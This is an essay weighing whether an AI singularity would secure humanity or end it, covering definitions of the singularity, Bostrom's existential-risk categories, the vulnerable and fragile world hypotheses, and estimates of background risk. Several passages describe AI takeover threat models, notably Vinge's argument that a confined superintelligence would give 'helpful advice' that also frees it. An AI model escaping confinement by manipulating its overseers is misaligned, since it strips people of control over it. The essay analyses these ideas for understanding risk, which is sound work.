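# Whether an AI singularity would stabilise human civilisation or end it

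## What "singularity" and "extinction" mean, and why they are set against each other

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technological change, usually because of artificial intelligence (AI), becomes too fast for humans to control or predict. Human extinction is the death of every human being. Futurists often present the two as alternative outcomes of AI, in which either the singularity makes civilisation safe or humanity dies out. Some go further and argue that a civilisation with nuclear weapons and engineered diseases is already in danger, and that superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every field, could stabilise it.

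That claim is about sixty years old. In 1965 I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking machines, opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by writing that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He later changed his mind. In 1998 a computing society gave him an award and asked him for a short biography. The documentary maker James Barrat, who got a copy from Good's assistant, reports in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that Good now suspected "survival" in his old sentence should be "extinction". Good thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared humans to lemmings.

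### Three senses of the singularity

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity stops having a finite value. Some growth equations have one, such as the physicist Heinz von Foerster's equation for world population. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the word to history in 1958, when he recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human affairs. Later writers gave it at least three meanings. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguished them in a 2007 essay on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded.

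One meaning of "singularity" is accelerating growth. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, defined it in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* as a future period of change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. He expected it around 2045 and called it neither utopian nor dystopian. On this view, technological change accelerates because each generation of tools helps to build the next, while people intuitively expect change to continue at the pace they have already seen. The strong form of the view adds that progress follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so a forecaster can date the arrival of AI by extending them. An exponential curve doubles at a steady interval forever and has no mathematical singularity, so Kurzweil's date marks a level of change on the curve rather than a break in it.

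The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from Good's paper, which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers uses "singularity" to mean this feedback loop. Yudkowsky compares the loop to a nuclear chain reaction, because it explodes only if each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If that average, *k*, is 0.5, one initial improvement leads to a total of two, because 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on adds up to 2. If *k* is 0.9, the total is ten. If *k* is above 1, the total has no limit, and at 1.1 the fiftieth further round brings more than a hundred times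 as much improvement as the initial one. Physical limits would stop the process somewhere, so the claim is that machines would far surpass human ability before reaching those limits.

*Three types of intelligence explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, divides the loop into three, in which AI improves AI software, chip technology and chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays, because a round takes only as long as training a new model, and the chip-production loop has the longest, because it requires building factories. An explosion could come from software alone, from software and chip technology together, or only once all three loops are running. Good's argument therefore does not establish how fast an explosion would be. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely but predicts a slow one.

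The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used "singularity" to mean a limit to prediction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, he argued that technology would soon create minds greater than human ones. He named four routes: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if such minds appeared before 2005 or after 2030. Once they did, he wrote, existing models of the world would be useless, and he described science-fiction writers running into "an opaque wall across the future". Yudkowsky explains the idea with the chess computer Deep Blue. To know where it will move, a person must play as well as it does, so nobody can foresee the acts of a much smarter mind.

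The three ideas support each other in their modest forms but, as Yudkowsky points out, conflict in their strong forms. Someone who extends today's computing trends to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, is predicting what is unpredictable on Vinge's view and assuming steady progress where Good's argument implies a sudden acceleration. If nobody can foresee anything beyond the singularity, nobody can foresee whether it will bring safety or extinction. Vinge did not apply his limit that strictly, since he went on to describe good and bad futures in some detail.

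The term "singularity" is still used loosely. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the world was now in the singularity, but he described one continuous exponential curve with no decisive tipping point, which matches Kurzweil's meaning but hardly Vinge's. The narrower term "takeoff" is more useful for comparing risks. It means the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, whether that takes days or decades, and it either happens or does not.

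### Extinction, catastrophe, collapse and loss of control

Popular writing tends to confuse "extinction" with "existential risk" and "existential catastrophe". In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted disasters by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A stolen car is personal and endurable, and a fatal crash is personal and terminal. An existential risk is global and terminal. It threatens either to end all "Earth-originating intelligent life" or to drastically and permanently reduce what such life could become. An existential catastrophe occurs if either outcome happens, so extinction is one of several kinds of existential catastrophe.

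Bostrom named four kinds of existential risk. In a "bang", intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster. In a "crunch", humans live on but never develop beyond their present condition. In a "shriek", an advanced posthuman form of life arises but realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", an advanced civilisation slowly and irreversibly loses the things people value.

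Collapse is the loss of large-scale social order, and a population may recover from it. Bostrom thought humanity could recover from a conventional world war or a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, however horrible. He was less sure it could recover from the fall of industrial civilisation as a whole. Their ancestors might have used up the easily reached coal, oil and minerals, although surviving technical knowledge would help survivors rebuild. If they never rebuilt, the collapse would become a crunch.

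*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, calls Bostrom's bar for existential risk unnecessarily high because it relegates mass suffering on a planetary scale to a lesser class of risk. This is a fair complaint about how much attention a disaster deserves, but recoverable loss still differs from permanent loss. Comparing a singularity with extinction requires that distinction, since both are supposed to settle the future permanently.

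Disempowerment is the permanent loss of human control over the future, with or without extinction. The closest category in Bostrom's 2002 scheme is the one he called "shrieks". In one shriek, a single uploaded mind (a human mind running on a computer) improves itself faster than anyone can follow, then prevents everyone else from doing the same. Vinge thought physical extinction might not be the most frightening result of a singularity. He asked readers to think of how humans treat animals, and imagined human-level minds being used as low-level components of much larger ones.

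### Whether AI successors would count as survival

If intelligent machines outlasted every human and went on to build their own civilisation, humanity would be extinct by the plain definition. Whether this would also be an existential catastrophe is disputed, because Bostrom's definition of that term refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include machines built on Earth.

His own examples suggest otherwise. Among the bangs, which he defines as the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, he lists a badly programmed superintelligence that annihilates humankind. Someone asks it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. The machine survives and is certainly intelligent, so this counts as extinction only if survival requires more than intelligence of some kind. It may require minds that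 carry on something people have reason to value, which this machine would not do.

The roboticist Hans Moravec, in a 1988 book, and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in a 1994 article, argued in favour of robots succeeding humanity. They argued that robots would be humanity's "mind children", and that people who are content to leave the world to their biological children should be content to leave it to robots. The analogy is flawed because biological children do not normally require everyone else to die, and they inherit human needs and feelings without engineering. Bostrom raised an objection that applies even if the successors are admirable: many people now alive want very much not to die, and a good future might have to contain as many of them as possible.

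Vinge hoped for something in between, in which "humans themselves would become their own successors" through gradual enhancement and anyone who stayed unaltered would be treated kindly. Nobody would have to die in such a future, but he still doubted that it would preserve what people mean by survival. A mind that grows for thousands of years may look back and feel little connection to the person it began as.

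A world of thriving machines and no people is a case of human extinction, but people disagree about how bad it would be. They disagree partly about values. Some think what matters is the survival of particular people and their species, while others think it is the continuation of knowledge, love and whatever else people prize. They also disagree about the factual question of whether machines would have any of those things.

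### A process and an outcome

A singularity is a process and extinction is an outcome, so they are not strict alternatives. A singularity may end in extinction, as Vinge thought it might. Extinction may also happen without a singularity, or neither may happen. Combining whether a singularity happens with the range of possible outcomes gives six cases.

| | Secure survival | Survival without control | Extinction |
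|---|---|---|---|
| **Takeoff** | Humans become their own successors and treat the unaltered kindly, as in Vinge's best case | A small group chooses the goals of the first superintelligence and rules through it, one of Bostrom's shrieks | A badly programmed superintelligence kills everyone in pursuit of a mathematical answer, one of Bostrom's bangs |
| **No takeoff** | Computer hardware stops improving and people live in a "golden age" without further progress, as Vinge imagined | A world government with advanced surveillance halts development for good, one of Bostrom's crunches | A tyrant or terrorist releases an engineered virus with long latency and high mortality, another of Bostrom's bangs |

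Some of the examples fit their cells only roughly. Under a permanent world government, or a clique with a superintelligence, a few humans keep control while everyone else loses it. Vinge's golden age is prosperous, but he did not explain what its inhabitants would do about nuclear weapons. A world without takeoff remains exposed to such dangers unless people find other ways to reduce them.

The popular framing contrasts a takeoff that ends well with extinction and leaves out the other outcomes. It also fails to distinguish the two routes to extinction, which call for opposite policies. If humanity is most likely to be killed by a misaligned superintelligence (one that does not pursue what its makers or humanity intend), that is a reason to prevent a takeoff, but if the most likely cause is an engineered plague that a superintelligence could have stopped, that is a reason to speed one up.

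Vinge would have objected that nobody can choose between the rows. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that a country which forbids it only ensures that somebody else gets it first. He thought the lower row would happen only if the technology failed. A minority at a 1992 workshop had conjectured that single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, which would have made the computers of the day as much as ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain.

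### How the two became alternatives

Vinge's subtitle was *How to Survive in the Post-Human Era* because he thought the singularity was close to inevitable and saw survival as a question about what came after it. He doubted that people could confine the machines it produced. A confined mind thinking a million times faster than its keepers would, over years of its own time, come up with "helpful advice" that would also set it free. He thought building rules into the machine would fail too, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. People could still choose the starting conditions, but he compared this to setting off an avalanche, where a small nudge matters a great deal and nobody is sure which nudge is right.

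Mark Potts, a writer in the Extropian movement of technological optimists, coined the term "singularitarian" in 1991 for anyone who believed in the concept of the singularity. It soon came to mean an activist who works to bring the singularity about. In 2000 Yudkowsky wrote *The Singularitarian Principles*, which described the singularity as a secular event that was possible and beneficial. That year he also co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. At first he wanted to speed up the singularity's arrival, but within eight months he had begun to worry that high intelligence does not bring benevolence, and he turned to making AI friendly. The institute later declined to predict whether the intelligence explosion would go well or badly, on the ground that nobody could usefully intervene in a predetermined outcome.

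Outsiders still often heard a religious story of salvation or doom. The science journalist John Horgan wrote in 2008 that the singularity was a religious vision and that engineers should work on real problems such as nuclear proliferation and climate change. Kurzweil answered that his forecasts rest on data about computing power. His answer defends the trend in computing but does not address whether the outcome would be safe.

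Bostrom's 2002 paper supplied the other half of the contrast. It ranked superintelligence, the technology that singularitarians had placed their hopes in, in one list of hazards with nuclear war, engineered viruses and asteroids. Bostrom noted that nearly all the serious hazards came from human activity. His "subjective opinion", which he did not derive from a calculation, was that it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent. He also warned that people judge futures partly by the films and novels they know, and so overrate the likelihood of those that make a good story. That warning applies to both sides of the contrast, since rescue by a godlike machine and war against one both make good stories. People may therefore underrate the table's less dramatic outcomes, such as a world that stagnates under a permanent government.

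### State risk and transition risk

A clearer comparison needs three more terms: hazard rate, state risk and transition risk. A person walking home on the verge of a busy road, with a pavement only on the far side, can illustrate all three. The hazard rate is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given survival up to then. Here it is the small chance that a walker who is still unhurt will be hit by a car in the next minute. State risk is danger that accumulates for as long as someone stays in a vulnerable condition, such as walking on the verge. Transition risk is the danger of leaving that condition, here by crossing to the pavement. The walker faces it only once, and it does not grow with the distance left to walk. Staying on the verge may be wiser for a two-minute walk, but crossing is probably wiser for an hour's walk.

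A reference page on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, traces the distinction between state and transition risks to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, though some mentions of it are older. The page's example of a state risk is an asteroid strike, which is more likely to have happened by 2030 than by 2029. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics are also state risks. They are part of the background risk, which includes everything except superintelligence, whose arrival is a transition.

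If the yearly risk of catastrophe is a constant *h*, the chance of catastrophe over *T* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*. At an illustrative rate of 0.1 per cent a year, that is about 9.5 per cent over a century and about 63 per cent over a thousand years. If a takeoff carries a one-off risk *p* and leaves a new yearly risk *h′*, it improves the odds of survival when (1 − *p*)(1 − *h′*)^*T* is greater than (1 − *h*)^*T*. A takeoff that removed the yearly risk completely would therefore improve the odds of surviving the coming century at any *p* below about 9.5 per cent. If it only halved the yearly risk, the limit would drop to about 4.9 per cent. If it raised the yearly risk, it would worsen the odds even if *p* were zero.

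People who agree about how dangerous superintelligence is can therefore still disagree about the singularity, because they assume different background risks or look ahead over different lengths of time. They can also disagree about which outcomes to count. Anyone who regards permanent loss of control as a catastrophe has to add its probability to *p*, and also has to add the chance of a permanent world tyranny to *h*. Once they have settled which outcomes count and how far ahead to look, the opposition between singularity and extinction becomes a question of whether a takeoff removes more state risk than it adds in transition risk.

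## How fragile civilisation is without superintelligence

Whether a takeoff would improve humanity's odds depends partly on the yearly risk civilisation faces without one. Two hypotheses give reasons to expect this risk to be high or to grow. One concerns a single disastrous invention, the other the growing dependence of ordinary technologies on each other. Neither includes a numerical estimate of the risk, and the figures available from fossils, the lifespans of past states and the history of nuclear crises measure very different events.

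### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is a possible idea or invention. White balls are beneficial, grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has drawn many white and grey balls but no black one. Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than special care, and points out that people cannot un-invent things.

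Bostrom's main illustration is the atomic bomb, which requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. He imagines that Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had instead found that a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery were enough to make a bomb. To persuade colleagues to keep quiet, Szilard would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. A government could have closed its physics departments, but scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, a few cities are destroyed and governments might then have confiscated glass and batteries and executed people on the spot for owning them.

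The hypothesis states that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot watch people closely enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something that nearly everyone condemns.
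- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- Human motives vary widely. Most actors pursue money, power or comfort, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

"Devastation" here means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom chose this threshold, which is far short of extinction, because a disaster of that size would already justify drastic prevention. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

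The lack of a black ball so far is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be left to observe an invention that had killed everyone. This survivorship bias is much smaller for devastation as Bostrom defines it, since most people could survive such an event and record it.

Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability. In a Type-1 vulnerability, mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups, as with the glass-and-battery bomb. How easy it has to be depends on how much damage each attack does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build a small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if the same group could make a pathogen capable of killing billions with the same effort, civilisation would probably last only a few years.

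A Type-2a vulnerability gives powerful actors a strong incentive to cause mass destruction. During the Cold War, missile submarines helped keep the peace because neither superpower could find and sink the other's fleet, so each could always retaliate. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, the side that struck first might have escaped almost unharmed, and mutual fear could have started a war. In a Type-2b vulnerability, many people each do slight damage that adds up to devastation. Bostrom's example is a planet where greenhouse gases cause 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of about three.

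The remaining type, Type-0, is an accident that even well-coordinated people would cause, because the technology carries a hidden risk. Bostrom imagines a physics experiment that converts the Earth into a strange form of matter. Physicists have calculated that the chance is negligible, but such calculations can be wrong. American scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test in 1954 would yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would not contribute to the reaction.

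### Policing, world government and their critics

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world. He rejects halting all invention as unrealistic, and as catastrophic if it succeeded, though he favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He also expects little from changing people's motives. Nobody knows how many people would have to be willing to use a new weapon destructively before it devastated civilisation, and the possible numbers span several orders of magnitude. Halving the number of such people covers only about a third of one order of magnitude, so he estimates that it would reduce Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent.

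That leaves preventive policing and global governance. To show what policing might require, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI software classifies what the wearer is doing, and officers review anything suspicious. He calculates that it would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. A government would have to build it before the dangerous discovery, because there might be only days or hours of warning. Policing inside borders does not stop states that want to strike first, so Type-2a vulnerabilities call for an authority that can compel states. This could be a dominant superpower or a singleton, a world order with one highest decision-making agency, run by humans or a superintelligence.

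Both remedies could be dangerous. Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and that a captured world government might never permit an alternative. He does not judge whether the benefits outweigh these risks. A permanent tyranny would be an existential catastrophe, so his remedies could reduce one part of the background risk while increasing another.

The main published criticism of Bostrom's urn is that it makes invention look random. Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that engineers develop technologies in steps, each building on neighbouring ones, so researchers could map the "tech tree", find the dangerous branches in advance and avoid developing them. He compares Bostrom to a driver who despairs of repairing his car because it has tens of thousands of parts, whereas a mechanic knows what each group of parts does.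 On this view, governments should direct technological development instead of waiting to police dangers after they appear.

Bostrom partly anticipated the objection. He concedes that slowing only the dangerous technologies makes no sense if every ball is a surprise, and he suggests a modified urn in which a ball's texture gives a clue to its colour. The hypothesis also does not depend on the urn, since it is only that a dangerous capability will eventually arrive. The disagreement is therefore about how far ahead anyone can foresee new technologies. Ćirković supports his optimism with a list of experts who wrongly declared things impossible, but their mistakes do not show that this particular map is possible. A good map might also be dangerous, as Szilard's secret was, because it would show the apocalyptic residual where to look.

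Ćirković also disputes that the residual is a fixed group. He thinks totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalise many of its members, so resisting totalitarianism would shrink the group and heavy surveillance might enlarge it. His main example is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who betrays humanity after the Cultural Revolution destroys her family. The mechanism is plausible, but a fictional example is not evidence of how common it is.

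### Collapse without a disastrous invention

The urn metaphor also treats inventions as separate objects. *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (Manheim, 2020) replaces the urn with a robot that searches a landscape for rewards. The robot may step into a trap, which corresponds to a black ball, but it may also dig until the ground gives way. Similarly, a civilisation could collapse as white and grey balls accumulate. So proving that no single invention could destroy civilisation would not show that civilisation is safe.

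In its simplest form, the argument is that a system that needs all its components is more likely to fail the more components it has. If there are *n* components, and component *i* fails independently with probability *F*ᵢ, the system fails with probability 1 − (1 − *F*₁)(1 − *F*₂)…(1 − *F*ₙ). If each component has a 1 per cent chance of failing, a system with ten components has a 9.6 per cent chance of failing, and one with a hundred has a 63 per cent chance. Backups reduce these figures, so the formula shows the direction of the effect but not its size in any real system.

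Manheim uses farming as an example. A traditional farm needed a family, a blacksmith and draft animals, and it could often borrow what it lacked from a neighbour, because farms seldom failed together. A modern farm needs satellite positioning, specialised computer chips, remote servers and software that tracks supplies. Many farms rely on the same services, so one failure can stop them all, and the people who knew how to manage without those services have retired.

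He hypothesises that if technological development continues indefinitely, fragility will grow until a shock large enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain. He accepts that the hypothesis fails if any of its three assumptions is false. The first is that new technology will keep favouring efficiency over resilience in at least one critical system, such as agriculture or transport. The second is that economic growth will not create enough abundance to make backups cheap. The third is that weaknesses will stay hard to find.

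For fragile systems to bring down a whole civilisation, three further conditions must hold:

- People cannot go back to simpler technology, because the equipment and skills have gone or other systems depend on the new version.
- Failures are rare enough for systems to grow far too complex to maintain or replace before a failure comes.
- Failures spread from one system to the next, or many systems share a single point of failure.

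There is some evidence that firms depend on the same distant suppliers. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from one factory, which had shut down. Research on consumer goods, health care and manufacturing found that 12 to 13 per cent of firms' direct suppliers relied on the same suppliers further back. Manheim also gives an economic reason to expect the problem to persist. A firm's failure may damage everyone who depends on it, but the firm can lose no more than its own existence, so firms spend less on resilience than would be best for society. This spending may make failures rarer without making them impossible, which gives systems longer to grow before one fails. A long period without a serious failure could then be a sign of accumulating danger. Treating it as a sign of safety would be a form of survivorship bias,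 because the systems in use today are the ones that have not yet failed.

None of Manheim's examples came close to a collapse. The pigment factory caused trouble for carmakers, and an outage at the software company Salesforce briefly interrupted sales work. He also grants that computer networks are robust because engineers designed them to be, so fragility can be prevented where somebody pays to do so. His most convincing point is that hidden dependence is growing, and his least convincing is that a failure would spread everywhere and nobody could rebuild.

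Manheim and Bostrom agree that global governance and restrictions on technology could help. They differ about policing and changing people's motives, which do little against fragility because a fragile civilisation can collapse without anyone intending harm. Manheim would instead direct research towards technologies that increase resilience, and ask researchers to consider how each new technology might fail and what else would fail with it. His argument also counts against the High-tech Panopticon, which would be another complex system that the whole world depended on.

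### What survival so far says about extinction

Bostrom and Manheim are both concerned with dangers that people create. These can be compared with natural dangers, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, whose likely size is limited by how long humans have already survived. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates that limit from fossil dates. If the yearly rate of natural extinction is a constant *μ*, the chance of surviving *t* years is *e*^(−*μt*). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. At a rate of about 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long is one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 the chance is one in ten, so the true rate is probably below that too. If survival is counted from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the rate is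 probably below 1 in 870,000.

Survivorship bias could distort this calculation, since only a species that lasted long enough to develop science could make it. The researchers therefore modelled a species that must reach an extra stage, such as language or writing, before it can study its own past. In their simplest model, the bias never raised the ceiling on the extinction rate by as much as a factor of two, even when that stage normally took billions of years. If extinction were frequent, the few species to reach science would mostly have reached it early and would have a short history, so a long history is still evidence of a low extinction rate.

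The bias becomes severe only if science takes a long and almost fixed time to develop, with practically no chance of arriving early. The researchers find this implausible because some people in Africa made art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before these became widespread in Europe. Their ceiling also fits the fossil record, in which the median human-like species lasted about 620,000 years, and the record of mass extinctions, which have occurred about once every 30 million years.

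The bound covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined, so it excludes nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. To show how those might compare, Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors use President Kennedy's reported guess that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis were "somewhere between one out of three and even". If one nuclear war in a thousand killed everyone, the extinction risk in 1962 alone would have been more than four times their highest ceiling on natural extinction risk. The calculation rests on a guess and an illustrative figure, but it shows how easily human-made risk could exceed natural risk. This supports Bostrom's focus on technology but doesn't show that any black ball exists.

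### How often states end, and how often they collapse

Historians have many more collapses than extinctions to study. In his 1988 book *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, the anthropologist Joseph Tainter explained collapse in a way close to Manheim's. He argued that a society solves problems by adding officials, specialists and infrastructure, and that each addition tends to cost more and achieve less than the one before, until the society can no longer absorb a shock it would once have survived.

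If complexity accumulates like this, older states should be more vulnerable. Marten Scheffer and colleagues tested the idea on 324 pre-modern states with survival analysis, which researchers use to study human mortality. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) reports that the risk that a state would end rose steeply over its first two centuries and then levelled off. The team suggested environmental damage and growing inequality as possible causes. An earlier study of 42 empires had found no effect of age, but the rise appeared in both databases that Scheffer's team used, according to an article on the website Resilience.

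A more detailed record comes from the south-western United States. In *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021) compared annual data on building and climate over eight centuries. They found five transformations, with a loss of resilience systematically preceding collapse. These transformations were shifts to new beliefs, social practices and building styles, which are far less drastic than the disappearance of a people.

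The word "end" causes a similar problem in the larger study, which drew partly on the MOROS database compiled by Luke Kemp of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, explains that an end date may mark a full collapse of institutions, a change of political form such as Rome's from republic to empire, or merely a new dynasty after a coup. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, which simulates states in the Old World, shows how much this could matter. Only 30 per cent of its simulated states collapsed from within, and growing neighbours annexed the rest. The largest simulated empires all collapsed from within, partly because few rivals were strong enough to conquer them. If that holds for real empires, it is a concern for a global civilisation, which has no outside rival to absorb it.

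Survivorship bias affects the records of states in two ways. Short-lived states are more likely to have left no trace, so the known ones probably lasted longer than average. The missing states would also make the risk in a state's early years look too low, which could explain some of the apparent rise in risk with age. Weaker states were also less likely to reach two centuries, so the risk may level off after that because the remaining states were stronger. Kemp also excluded 30 polities because their dates were too uncertain or it was unclear that they were states. These include the Maya, Minoan Crete and the Indus Valley civilisation, whose collapses are among the most famous.

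People generally survived the collapse of their states, and sometimes did better without them. In his 2025 book *Goliath's Curse*, Kemp argues that ordinary people have often fared better in collapses than the elite, but he doubts that this would be true again. *thought for today a world in chains* (Bacchus, 2026) quotes a passage in which Kemp predicts that a future collapse could be permanent, and ranks self-destruction as the most likely of three futures, ahead of lasting oppression and democratic control. We can't tell from past recoveries whether he is right, because when a state fell, others nearby usually survived, whereas a modern collapse could reach everyone at once.

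### The yearly chance of nuclear war

Nuclear-armed states have never fought a nuclear war with each other, so estimates of its likelihood depend on near misses. Alfano (2026), in *When Communication Enables Catastrophe*, multiplies the frequency of dangerous incidents by the chance that an incident escalates to a nuclear exchange. He lists eight incidents, seven of them between 1950 and 1991, including the Cuban Missile Crisis and a false missile warning in the Soviet Union in 1983. The eighth was a false alarm over a Norwegian rocket in 1995. For countries that keep their weapons on high alert, he estimates a risk of about 0.1 to 2 per cent a year.

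Alfano stresses that this range depends largely on his assumptions about escalation. Seven incidents in 42 years is one every six years. At that frequency, a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent means that about one incident in 170 escalates, and a risk of 2 per cent means about one in eight. None of these incidents escalated, which is compatible with either rate. Secrecy adds to the uncertainty. If half of all incidents never became public, the calculated risk doubles for a given chance of escalation. But the hidden incidents did not lead to war either, which is a reason to think escalation is less likely.

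Alfano also distinguishes a baseline rate, which averages over calm years and crises, from an estimate for a single crisis. People often confuse the two. Kennedy's odds applied to October 1962 and would be absurd as a yearly average, since at one in three a year the chance of avoiding war for ten years would be under 2 per cent.

The record of near misses may also understate the danger, because a war that killed everyone would have left no one to record it. This survivorship bias matters more for deadlier wars. If an exchange in 1962 had killed a tenth of humanity, the survivors would certainly have recorded it, so the bias hardly affects the estimated rate of exchanges that most people would survive.

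A nuclear exchange would not necessarily cause a global collapse, and humanity could survive one if it did. Large nuclear wars could block sunlight and ruin harvests, but researchers have studied emergency foods and island refuges that might keep some people alive. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would cause extinction only if it killed virtually everyone across the many environments where people live, left any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce, and defeated human attempts to adapt.

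### Background risk on a common scale

The philosopher Toby Ord, who helped calculate the natural extinction bound, made the best-known estimates that cover all these dangers. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next century at one in six, and the chance of one caused by AI at one in ten. His other main figures were one in 30 for engineered pandemics, one in 30 for unforeseen human-made dangers, one in 50 for other human-made dangers, one in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and one in 10,000 for all natural risks together. His estimates imply a risk without AI of about 9 per cent if these other figures are combined, or about 7 per cent if AI is removed from his rounded total.

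The table converts these estimates to the same units with the formula for accumulated risk from the previous section. For states, it uses the median lifespan of about 200 years that *A Dynamic Network Model of Societal Complexity and Resilience* gives for pre-modern societies. It treats the risk as constant, which is a simplification if states age. The row for internal collapse applies the 30 per cent share from the simulation of Old World states.

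| Event | Chance per year | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|
| Natural extinction, ceiling from 200,000 years of *Homo sapiens* | below 0.007% | below 0.7% |
| Natural extinction, probable ceiling from two million years of *Homo* | below 0.00012% | below 0.012% |
| Extinction through nuclear war, if one war in 1,000 kills everyone | 0.0001–0.002% | 0.01–0.2% |
| Existential catastrophe from everything except AI (Ord) | 0.08–0.09% | 7–9% |
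| Internal collapse of one pre-modern state | 0.1% | 10% |
| End of one pre-modern state for any reason | 0.35% | 29% |
| Nuclear exchange under high alert | 0.1–2% | 10–87% |

Kemp's figures imply a higher annual rate of collapse for the largest empires than for ordinary states. According to Peace Magazine's review of *Goliath's Curse*, he puts the average lifespan of these empires at 155 years, equivalent to about 0.65 per cent a year. But these rates apply to individual states and empires, so they do not estimate the chance that civilisation as a whole will collapse.

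Without superintelligence, the risk of extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe is somewhere between about 0.01 per cent and about 9 per cent a century. The low estimate assumes that nuclear war is the only serious danger and would rarely wipe out humanity, while the high estimate uses Ord's figures. A nuclear exchange is much more likely, with a chance of somewhere between one in ten and almost nine in ten a century if states keep their weapons on high alert.

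Nearly all of Ord's non-AI risk comes from engineered pandemics and from unforeseen and other human-made dangers, none of which has a track record. Alfano describes the evidence behind Ord's numbers as a mixture of sparse data, expert judgement and modelling assumptions, and Ord warned that each number could easily be three times too high or too low. His figure for nuclear war, 0.1 per cent a century, falls inside the range in the table, but this is a weak check because that range depends on the illustrative figure of one in a thousand from a paper he co-wrote.

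The range also depends on whether survivors could rebuild. If one nuclear exchange in ten led to permanent collapse, the existential risk from nuclear war alone would be between 1 and 18 per cent a century, even if nobody expected it to cause extinction. Anyone who uses background risk to decide when to launch superintelligence therefore has to judge how likely recovery is as well as how often disasters happen.

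## The argument that superintelligence would make civilisation safer

A civilisation that faced a background risk of destruction of 5 per cent a century would have less than one chance in a hundred of surviving for a hundred centuries. Some writers have concluded that humanity should want superintelligence early, because it could remove dangers that people cannot remove by themselves. They first made this argument around 2000, when the danger they had in mind was nanotechnology.

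### Facing superintelligence first

Nanotechnology here means machines that build objects atom by atom. People who took it seriously feared cheap new weapons and "grey goo", a disaster in which tiny robots copy themselves until they consume all life on Earth. On a mailing list in March 1999, den Otter (1999) quoted Yudkowsky's estimate that humanity had at most a 30 per cent chance of survival. Yudkowsky expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015 and self-improving AI only around 2020, so he wanted AI built sooner. He was not sure that AI would treat people well. The next day, Brown (1999) quoted him as calling it a "fifty-fifty coinflip", but with a good result still about ten times as likely as all other good outcomes combined.

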